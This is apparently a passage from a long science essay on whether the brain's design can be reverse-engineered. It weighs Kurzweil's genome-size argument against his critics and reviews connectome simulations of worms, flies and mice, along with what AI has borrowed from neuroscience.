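Hiesinger also makes the stronger claim that replicating human intelligence requires running the growth process, with "no shortcuts". According to his book's publisher, Princeton University Press, he thinks the information in artificial networks also has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. Nanochat fits this description, since reading its code won't reveal the trained weights. But its programmers didn't need to predict the weights to build it, and anyone can copy the finished weights and skip the training.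 In principle, a sufficiently good scan of a grown brain would let engineers skip its growth in the same way.

Hiesinger told TechTalks that nobody had yet shown that a network with an evolved growth process could do anything deep learning could not. He considers a human "level" of intelligence a somewhat nonsensical idea, because a butterfly's intelligence is also general enough for a butterfly's life. His claim about growth concerns making a machine with specifically human intelligence, so an engineer who wants useful principles from the brain could accept his view and still leave out the growth.

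### How much machinery to leave out

A genome can be short because each instruction relies on complicated machinery to carry it out. In his first post on the dispute, Myers described the genome as a set of "molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". One such instruction might be "if this protein is present and that one is absent, make a certain receptor". The receptor's effect on a growing axon then depends on the many other molecules in the axon's tip.

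The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Translating a design from proteins and cells into an engineer's terms, such as circuits and learning rules, could make it much shorter or longer. Simulating the cell chemistry would avoid the translation, but it would also keep the detail that Kurzweil hopes to leave out.

Testing the components one at a time may not reveal which can be safely omitted, because the molecules that guide axons overlap in their functions. *The Genetics of Brain Wiring* points out that removing one component may have little effect by itself but make the system more sensitive to changes in others. A modeller who deleted every component that seemed unnecessary in such tests could produce a brain that didn't develop.

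Some of the brain's detail might reduce to a simple goal. *Memory, modelling and Marr*, a commentary on the theorist David Marr's 1971 theory of memory, suggests that connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons may vary so much in strength because cells adjust them to keep excitation from outweighing inhibition. If so, an engineer could replace a long list of connection strengths with one rule about balance. But the commentary warns that the evidence for such rules would be patterns buried deep in molecular data, and that scientists probably couldn't extract them unless they already understood the algorithm.

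Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought this kind of difficulty would keep growing. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which they published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, argues that scientists need more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. They wrote that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

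The genome is too small to hold separate instructions for every circuit, so evolution can't have refined the innate design of each one individually. But it could have refined thousands of cell types and hundreds of regions separately, and those would still take neuroscientists a long time to understand. The standard diagram of the cortex has also become more complicated as researchers have found pathways that the original sequence of layers didn't include.

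Progress can also make a subject simpler. One reader of Kling pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton's work exposed complexity nobody had known about. Both were right about physics, because Newton's laws replaced separate descriptions of each planet's path but also raised questions that took centuries to answer.

A week after Allen's essay appeared, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's book. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that a useful model can leave out most of the biology. Modeling a pancreas, for example, doesn't require simulating all the organelles, the tiny working parts inside each of its cells.

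Diabetes treatment supports Kurzweil's point about the pancreas. People with diabetes can use a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, controlled by a program that decides how much insulin to deliver, and none of this equipment simulates a cell. It works because physiologists know that the pancreas helps control blood sugar, and doctors can measure whether the device does the same. The device leaves out the digestive enzymes that the pancreas makes, since controlling blood sugar doesn't require them. Nobody can yet describe what most of the brain does that precisely, so it is hard to tell which details matter. Kurzweil's reply shows why a model can be simple once scientists understand a function, but his argument with Allen and Greaves was mainly about how long that understanding would take.

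Flight is a more encouraging precedent, because engineers built aeroplanes without understanding birds in detail. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who objects that inventors might have to evolve flying machines, learning from generations of crashes. Its imaginary optimist expects flight soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, which is what happened. Fusion power is less encouraging. Physicists worked out in the 1950s roughly how hot and dense a reactor's fuel has to be, then spent more than sixty years trying to build a reactor that could supply electricity. Neither case shows how hard the brain will be to reverse-engineer, but flight shows that engineers may need only one or two principles from a complicated animal.

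### Myers's missing baseline

Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades because knowledge was growing exponentially. Myers objected that exponential growth doesn't give a date unless Kurzweil can also measure how much scientists know now, how much they need to know and how fast they are learning. Similarly, he said, a penny in the bank won't make anyone a millionaire in 20 years just because interest compounds.

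The formula for exponential growth bears him out:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(knowledge needed ÷ knowledge now)

If knowledge doubles every year and scientists already have 1 percent of what they need, they will finish in about seven years. If they have a millionth, they will need 20 years. If knowledge doubles every five years instead, those times become 33 and 100 years. The size of the genome provides at best an upper limit on how much scientists need to know about the innate design. They can't use it to work out how much they already know or how quickly that knowledge doubles, and nobody measures progress in neuroscience in bytes.

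Allen and Greaves had much the same problem. In passages that knoxa quotes in *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that insights in brain science arrive irregularly and that breakthroughs don't come when predicted. This is a reason to distrust a precise forecast, including a pessimistic one. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, says their essay gives too little support to judge whether progress will be fast enough. It says a better assessment would need comparable measures of achievements and rates of progress.

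Myers also complained that Kurzweil hadn't explained how anyone would do the reverse-engineering. This was a little unfair, since Kurzweil had proposed scanning brains, but someone would still have to work out the principles from the scan data. Myers expected "a long hard slog" and recommended combining physiology, molecular biology, genetics and the study of development.

### The microprocessor test

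In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether more data would be enough to understand the brain by applying the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers fully understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

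This is also a test of whether a short design is easy to understand, because the chip's design is very short. If 12 bits are enough to name any wire, a list of what each transistor's three terminals connect to takes about 16,000 bytes, about half of what Kurzweil allowed for the wiring of the cerebellum. Jonas and Kording had the complete list.

They also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in one of its small internal stores, called registers, or communicates with the outside. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the processor uses a circuit made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this description without memorising what each transistor does.

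The researchers used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play them properly, so it only started them up. To mimic brain injuries, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

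The other methods also found patterns, some of them real:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "types", including ones that hold data or control registers | all the transistors are physically the same type |
| Recording single transistors | some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | the five examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
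| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | rhythms that differed between areas, much like brain waves | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Inferring which areas influence others | some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | the accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | close matches with the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | the signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

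Jonas and Kording concluded that, even with perfect data, the methods fell well short of giving a satisfying understanding of the chip. In some ways the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has thousands of types of cell, nothing in it happens by chance, and the researchers could change any part of it.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip running video games, but they were cautious about applying their results to brains. A small team designed the chip in a few years, while brains evolved, and a neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. They described their use of the methods as naive and granted that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as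 one sum. A general-purpose processor is also an awkward stand-in for a brain because the games are in the software. No experiment on the chip alone could reveal the rules of *Donkey Kong*, whereas a fly's mushroom body contains both the circuit and what the fly has learned with it.

Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* considers a more systematic approach, in which scientists could work out what each module does and then use the wiring diagram to fit the modules together. This might yield a description that would satisfy an engineer. For a brain, however, nobody knows what the modules are, or whether it has a neat hierarchy of them.

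The test is good evidence that a complete wiring list and full recordings don't automatically reveal a design's principles, even when the design is short. But it isn't evidence that people can't find them, because anyone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could look for one and check it against the data. Jonas and Kording say much the same about brains. If the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but otherwise guessing and testing may never work.

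An engineer might not have to guess everything about how an adult brain works. People can read all of nanochat's code and weights without being able to explain how it produces a particular sentence, but they could still build it because they understood how to train it. If Byrnes is right about how much of the brain learns from scratch, an engineer could likewise build intelligence without explaining the adult brain's circuits.

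### Looking for the rules of construction

Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, two of the neuroscientists who proposed the canonical microcircuit, have used the small genome as a guide to research. They make their argument in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), where several brain researchers debate how to study something as large as the brain.

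Douglas and Martin estimate that a complete record of one human brain would take 10²² bytes, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and 1,000 bytes to describe each synapse every day for 10,000 days. Records of a hundred people would take 10²⁴ bytes (the paper prints 10²⁵). But an embryo builds the whole animal from about 10⁹ bytes of genetic information. Like Kurzweil, they infer that the brain is far simpler than its size suggests, and they conclude that full connectomes are probably "hugely redundant".

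The inference is too strong if it covers everything in the record, which would include learned content and chance events. But Douglas and Martin are looking for what brains have in common, so they would not need most of the record. They want researchers to find the rules by which a few precursor cells build a cortex, rather than reconstruct small pieces of single brains in full. Kerstjens, Douglas and colleagues attempt to find such rules by modeling axons that navigate by their family tree.

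Researchers can make a short design easier to find by proposing a growth rule, simulating it and comparing the result with real wiring. A rule that gets the broad layout right but the details wrong is still progress. Researchers can also rule out any proposal that requires more information than a genome can hold, or molecules that the animal doesn't make.

The other researchers disagreed about how much detailed mapping to give up. Javier DeFelipe, a cortical anatomist, agreed that a complete map of a tiny piece of one mouse's cortex can't reveal the general plan. He suggested looking for properties that recur in several areas of the cortex and in species from mice to monkeys, since these would probably apply to humans too. But he warned against oversimplifying, because human pyramidal neurons are not just larger versions of those in rodents. Gordon Shepherd, who studies the sense of smell,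 also wanted to look for regularities, and had found a similar basic circuit in the olfactory cortex, the hippocampus and the cortex of reptiles. Kathleen Rockland, an anatomist, thought the field needed both dense maps and selective sampling. She also wondered whether it was too early to look for principles, since chemists had to learn the properties of individual elements before arranging them in the periodic table.

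Rockland's caution seems sensible, because researchers can't check a proposed rule without good measurements of real wiring. Even a correct set of construction rules might not explain how the cortex produces thought. Someone who knew how a factory etches transistors onto silicon could make a working 6502 processor without knowing that part of it adds numbers. Douglas and Martin expect that understanding how the cortex builds itself will also give insight into how it processes information, but the genome's small size doesn't imply that it will.

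The genome's size limits how much innate design there is to understand. The 60 million bytes of functional DNA would fill about a hundred books of 100,000 words each. Leaving aside the decoder, whose length nobody knows, researchers would eventually run out of new instructions to discover, so the complexity brake can't slow the study of the innate design forever. People can read a hundred books and divide them among specialists. But a trained neural network can also fit in 60 million bytes, and nobody could learn how it works by reading its numbers in order. The genome's size isn't enough to determine whether the brain's design is more like the books or the network.

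## What attempts to build from the brain have achieved

Kurzweil's conclusion is partly a forecast about what engineers will build, so their results can count for or against it. In 2007 he told an audience that the cerebellum "has been reverse engineered", citing a simulation of how it learns skills. The simulation had far fewer neurons than a real cerebellum, though he said it would be easy to scale up.

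### Simulations of the cerebellum

He probably meant the simulation by Medina, Mauk and colleagues in Texas, which his 2005 book describes. It learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye. If the puff comes half a second after the tone starts, an animal learns to close its eyelid just before the puff, not as soon as it hears the tone. The cerebellum therefore has to measure time, though none of its cells is a clock. The simulation explains how it does so, which isn't obvious from the anatomy.

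In the simulation, granule cells excited Golgi cells, which inhibited the granule cells, so a steady tone activated a slowly changing set of granule cells. The puff activated the climbing fibres, and this weakened the synapses from whichever granule cells were active around then. After many repetitions, the Purkinje cells fell quiet shortly before the puff was due. Purkinje cells normally hold back the neurons that trigger a blink, so the eyelid closed at the right time.

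Kurzweil was right that the model would scale. In 2013 Mauk and colleagues described a version with more than a million cells. It learned the same eyelid response and also learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, once the researchers had chosen how to encode the pole's angle as mossy fibre signals and which mistakes should activate the climbing fibres. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues later ran a cerebellar network with tens of billions of neurons on a Japanese supercomputer.

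Neuroscientists still disagree about whether real cerebellums learn this way. Marr proposed that learning strengthens the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells, while Albus proposed that it weakens them. Masao Ito's laboratory observed this weakening in 1982, and simulations like Mauk's rely on it. But in 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues studied three strains of mutant mice whose synapses didn't weaken in the usual laboratory test, and the mice learned eyelid responses and other movements normally. Ito's group replied in 2016 that the synapses in some of these mice do weaken under other patterns of stimulation. Marr and Albus also expected few granule cells to be active at once, but later imaging of awake animals showed widespread activity.

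A bigger dispute concerns what the cerebellum is for. It is active during language and memory tasks as well as movement, and damage to it can impair planning and emotional control. Some researchers think its uniform circuit performs one operation on whatever signals it receives. Others, including Jörn Diedrichsen and colleagues in a 2019 review, take seriously the possibility that it does different things in different regions. Kurzweil's claim therefore holds for one kind of learning. Engineers can build a network modeled on the cerebellum that learns well-timed responses, but nobody yet knows what the same circuit contributes to language.

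### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet no simulation reproduces its whole range of behaviour.

A wiring diagram omits much of what a simulation needs. According to *Connectomes*, a review of the field, modellers have to infer whether a neuron's connections excite or inhibit their targets from the chemical it probably releases. They estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, although the two may not be proportional. The resulting simulation copies the wiring but relies on assumed dynamics and represents only a single state, while a living brain changes with hunger, hormones and learning.

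In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The worm's wiring diagram often predicted these responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to simulate the whole worm since 2011. In 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published one of the most complete models, with 136 of the worm's neurons. The team took the wiring and the neurons' shapes from measurements, but it had electrical recordings from only five neurons and used them to set the properties of the rest. A training program then adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in real worms. When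 the team connected this network to a simulated body, the simulated worm zigzagged towards food.

### The fly

The next species to have its whole brain mapped was the fruit fly, which has a far larger brain. In October 2024, FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, published a map of one female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Computer vision software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

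Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in the same month. They gave every neuron the same properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection followed from a single rule:

strength = sign × number of synapses × constant

The sign is plus for excitation and minus for inhibition, and the researchers found the constant by trial and error. Despite these simplifications, activating the simulated sugar sensors also activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and activating touch sensors on the antennae activated neurons that trigger grooming. Mineault suggests that such a crude model can work because fly brains are wired much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, while learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

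Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's motion vision with a network of 64 cell types. They took the wiring from the connectome and assumed that all neurons of a type shared the same unknown properties, so the model needed only about 700 adjustable numbers for tens of thousands of neurons. After they trained the network to detect motion, its activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Repetition helped a great deal because the researchers had to fit each cell type only once.

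In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon then published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company had combined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The combined system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

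1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the resulting activity.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into commands such as turning or walking faster.
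4. Separate controllers move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon Systems used existing walking controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly a small selection of descending neurons should affect the body. It compares this arrangement to driving, where an observer can predict much of what the car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. But real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. The company acknowledges that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'", since it has little effect on behaviour. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

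The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model produces much of the fly's movement. The walking controller turns even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a normal step. The foundation would judge an emulation by its internal activity, such as whether the neurons that serve as a fly's compass behave as they do in a living fly. By that standard, Eon's fly is a useful demonstration of how to connect existing models. Its connectome influences when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but the simulation provides little evidence about how a nervous system moves six legs.

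The 2024 map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry for leg movements. Two maps published in 2026 include it. The first appeared in Nature in June, as The Transmitter reported in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the paper describing this map, reports that most of the influence on neurons controlling muscles and organs comes from sensors in the same part of the body. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, and brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. If so, a fly's brain doesn't steer its body through a few simple commands.

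The second map, of a male fly, appeared in September. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Google helped make it, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date.

The map shows an average of only 14 neurons of each type, so outside the visual system a fly has little of the mass repetition that Kurzweil described. A table with one bit for every pairing of types would take about 17 million bytes before compression, roughly half of what the fly's genome can hold.

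It also shows that a small change in wiring can alter a lot of behaviour. Males and females respond differently to the same signals, yet just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes. Because those neurons connect to many others, 12 percent of the male's brain neurons are wired differently from the female's. Many of the neurons that differ express one or both of two genes that control sexual development. A genome can apparently produce two sets of behaviour by making a few changes to one design.

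Within days of the release, hobbyists had used the map to play *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly was overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, people had trained such a flexible program on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. Researchers have also begun to run the new maps without training, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports a mixed result in its subtitle: "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

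### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx*, a paper meant to show how misleading a realistic simulation can be. They connected a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. A worm has no legs, so its nervous system can't contain a plan for using a fly's six legs.

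The researchers kept the worm network fixed and placed adjustable artificial networks between it and the fly's body. They trained these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps changes that earn a higher score. The score measured how closely the legs followed the movements of real flies. After training, the fly walked realistically. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton said that scientists "need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work".

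Other models show that realistic walking doesn't require any particular brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues got realistic walking and flight from an artificial network with no connectome (*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*). Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained a network laid out according to the fly's own wiring (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, 2026).

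| Model | Wiring used | What moves the legs |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | fly brain | controllers trained to imitate flies |
| *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* | none | artificial network trained to imitate flies |
| *The digital sphinx* | worm nervous system | artificial network trained to imitate flies |
| Jin and colleagues | fly brain | the connectome-shaped network itself, after training |

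Such different models can all walk because training keeps changing the adjustable part until the output looks right, which can compensate for errors in the rest. A fixed network only has to produce activity varied enough for the trained part to pick out useful combinations. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's.

One of the scientists who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife complained that the researchers hadn't tried replacing the worm's wiring with random or shuffled connections. Two other reviewers thought the result might mean something. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically, so the training may have made use of a real rhythm in the worm's circuit. One of those two also asked how the researchers would have known their model was wrong if they had started with a fly's brain instead.

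Watching a brain emulation behave isn't enough to test it, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as work on the lobster's stomach showed. Better tests would be to predict recordings not used in training, or to scramble the wiring and see what gets worse. Jin and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. Their network with a fly's wiring needed less training than several networks with other layouts, which suggests that the fly's wiring suits its body, but doesn't show that the network controls the body as a fly does.

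### Mouse and rat cortex

The male fly map took 44 person-years of work, or one for every 3,800 neurons. That was no faster than the earlier female fly map, which took one person-year for every 4,200 neurons. At the male map's rate, a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take more than 18,000 person-years. Mapping one will require software that makes far fewer mistakes.

So far researchers have mapped only small pieces of the mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS Consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain. The team recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. They found more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, though people had checked the full wiring of only a small fraction of the neurons. In a related study, researchers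 trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice, and the network could predict how neurons would respond to kinds of image that weren't in its training data. None of this work produced behaviour, because a cube of visual cortex has no muscles to control and has lost its connections to the rest of the brain.

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, tried to make up for the shortage of data with general rules. In 2015 it published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and some 37 million synapses. The researchers had measured the shapes and electrical responses of many neurons, but only a few dozen of the nearly 2,000 possible kinds of connection between cell types. They predicted the rest mainly from where the branches of simulated neurons came close to each other, then removed connections until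 the numbers matched those found in experiments. The simulated tissue produced waves and bursts of activity like those in real cortex, but no behaviour.

This method depends on the assumption that a few rules can supply most of the detail. Later evidence supports the assumption but not the project's rule of predicting connections from how close neurons are. Granier and colleagues conclude from recent reconstructions of cortex that closeness is not enough, because neurons connect selectively to particular types of cell. A model built from closeness can therefore have realistic numbers of synapses and still connect the wrong cells.

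Markram also wanted to simulate a human brain, and in 2009 he said this was possible within ten years. This was the best-known aim of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow goals and its management, and the project reorganised and broadened its work. It ended in 2023, having spent about 600 million euros. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing tools and models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but it did not simulate a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and one of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls it a "failed" project that others should learn from.

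In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan announced that they had simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Computing power wasn't the main obstacle, since they could run a simulation of this size but still had to estimate most of the connections.

These projects tried to copy biology in detail, while Kurzweil had recommended finding the principles first. But he also expected better scans to reveal those principles. The worm, fly and mouse projects have produced excellent maps, which have helped researchers understand a few circuits well, such as the fly's compass and its motion detectors. Researchers still have no general method for getting from a map to an explanation, and Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their microprocessor.

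### Stanford's digital twin

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan that starts from brain recordings rather than wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of recordings, collected over five years from roughly 100 people (around 140 hours each). Private donors are paying, and Stanford hasn't disclosed how much.

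The volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), researchers will record each person's brain activity with two types of scanner. A powerful MRI machine shows where blood flow changes, to within about a millimetre. Magnetoencephalography measures the magnetic fields from neural activity, which shows when that activity happens, to within about a millisecond.

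Neither kind of recording can detect single neurons, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of them. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model constrained to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will recover finer detail than any of the three contains. The institute presents this as a hypothesis and expects the result to rival recordings from inside the brain.

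The hypothesis might be right for activity that many people share. But many different circuits could produce the same average over 50,000 neurons, and *The digital sphinx* shows how easily training can produce one that isn't the brain's. Researchers would need to test the model against recordings from electrodes in patients' brains before relying on its finer detail. Even without that detail, doctors would benefit from a good prediction of how a patient's brain will respond to a treatment, which the institute says is impossible today. The name "digital twin" overstates the plan, which doesn't include a map of anyone's synapses or a copy of anyone's memories.

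### What AI took from neuroscience

Building AI requires much less neuroscience than copying a brain does, and engineers have long borrowed individual ideas from the field. Artificial neural networks go back to attempts in the 1940s to describe neurons mathematically. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one angle in one place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network that applied the same small detectors all over an image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, later transformed computer vision.

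Zador also traces reinforcement learning, which was used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero, to the study of how animals learn. Much of that research was psychology and didn't depend on knowledge of brain circuits. In the 1990s, computer science influenced neuroscience instead, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used an algorithm from computer science to explain why dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to unexpected rewards.

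Kurzweil told his 2007 audience that Tomaso Poggio, an MIT vision researcher who had doubted that brain research would help, had greatly improved a computer vision program by copying the early stages of the visual cortex, at first without knowing why it worked. Kurzweil's team had similarly used findings about hearing to improve its speech-recognition software. Both fields have since moved to networks that learn most of this processing from data.

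The borrowed ideas "use the same detector everywhere" and "learn from the difference between expected and actual reward" each take only a few lines of code, which supports Kurzweil's view that the brain contains simple and useful principles. But researchers didn't need a connectome or the genome to find them. Zador himself attributes much of the progress in neural networks since the 1980s to faster computers and larger data sets. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation in 2017 and doesn't copy any known brain circuit.

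Some engineers still start from the brain. The best-known current effort is the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta in 2024. Like Kurzweil, Hawkins believes the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. In his theory, every cortical column learns complete models of objects by tracking where on the object its sensory input comes from, and the columns then vote on what the object is.

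The project's software, Monty, has modules that work this way. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested it on 77 digital models of household objects. Monty learned to recognise each object and tell which way it was facing by moving a sensor over it. It could then learn new objects without forgetting the old ones, and it needed far less computation than a standard vision network. These are real advantages, but the task was small, and Monty has not shown anything close to a language model's range of abilities.

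An earlier company, Vicarious, published a vision system in 2017 that was based partly on the visual cortex. It solved the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block bots. On one test of reading text in photographs, it beat a leading neural network while using 1/300 as much training data. The system didn't become the basis of general AI, and an Alphabet company bought most of Vicarious in 2022.

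### Zador's claim in late 2026

In 2019, Zador made a much stronger claim for the brain. He argued that people who say they want general intelligence from a machine actually want it to match human abilities so closely that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He accepted that planes fly faster and carry more than birds, but a plane can't dive into water for a fish. He thought computers that beat people at chess were limited in the same way. The AI of that time couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense.

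By late 2026 that assessment was badly out of date. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

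AI also does more ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its latest model in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

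Zador's claim that machines would need the same design principles as people was wrong for language and abstract reasoning. The systems of 2026 have no cortical columns, cell types or innate drives modelled on an animal's. He could reply that they are neural networks and therefore already resemble brains, but he was arguing for more neuroscience than the networks of 2019 contained.

Zador was also wrong about what AI needed to learn first. He recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse, because language and reasoning evolved recently and might be a small step once that foundation existed. AI learned to prove theorems without that foundation. This success does fit another part of his argument, though. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that abstract thought only seems hard because people are new to it, whereas perception and movement have evolved over a billion years.

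Zador's claim has held up best for movement, though not perfectly. He listed building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher as things no machine could do. But in September 2025 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, using a neural network trained on human demonstrations. Robots still lack the all-round agility of a squirrel, which copes with unfamiliar branches, wind and predators on a few watts of power.

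### Whether AI still needs the brain

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spent decades trying to explain how the brain learns, now thinks AI may not need to imitate the brain. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that a language model with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any person, so its learning algorithm may be better than the brain's. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat designs based on how researchers think the mind works. On this view, building general AI no longer depends on advances in neuroscience, and the record since 2019 strongly supports it.

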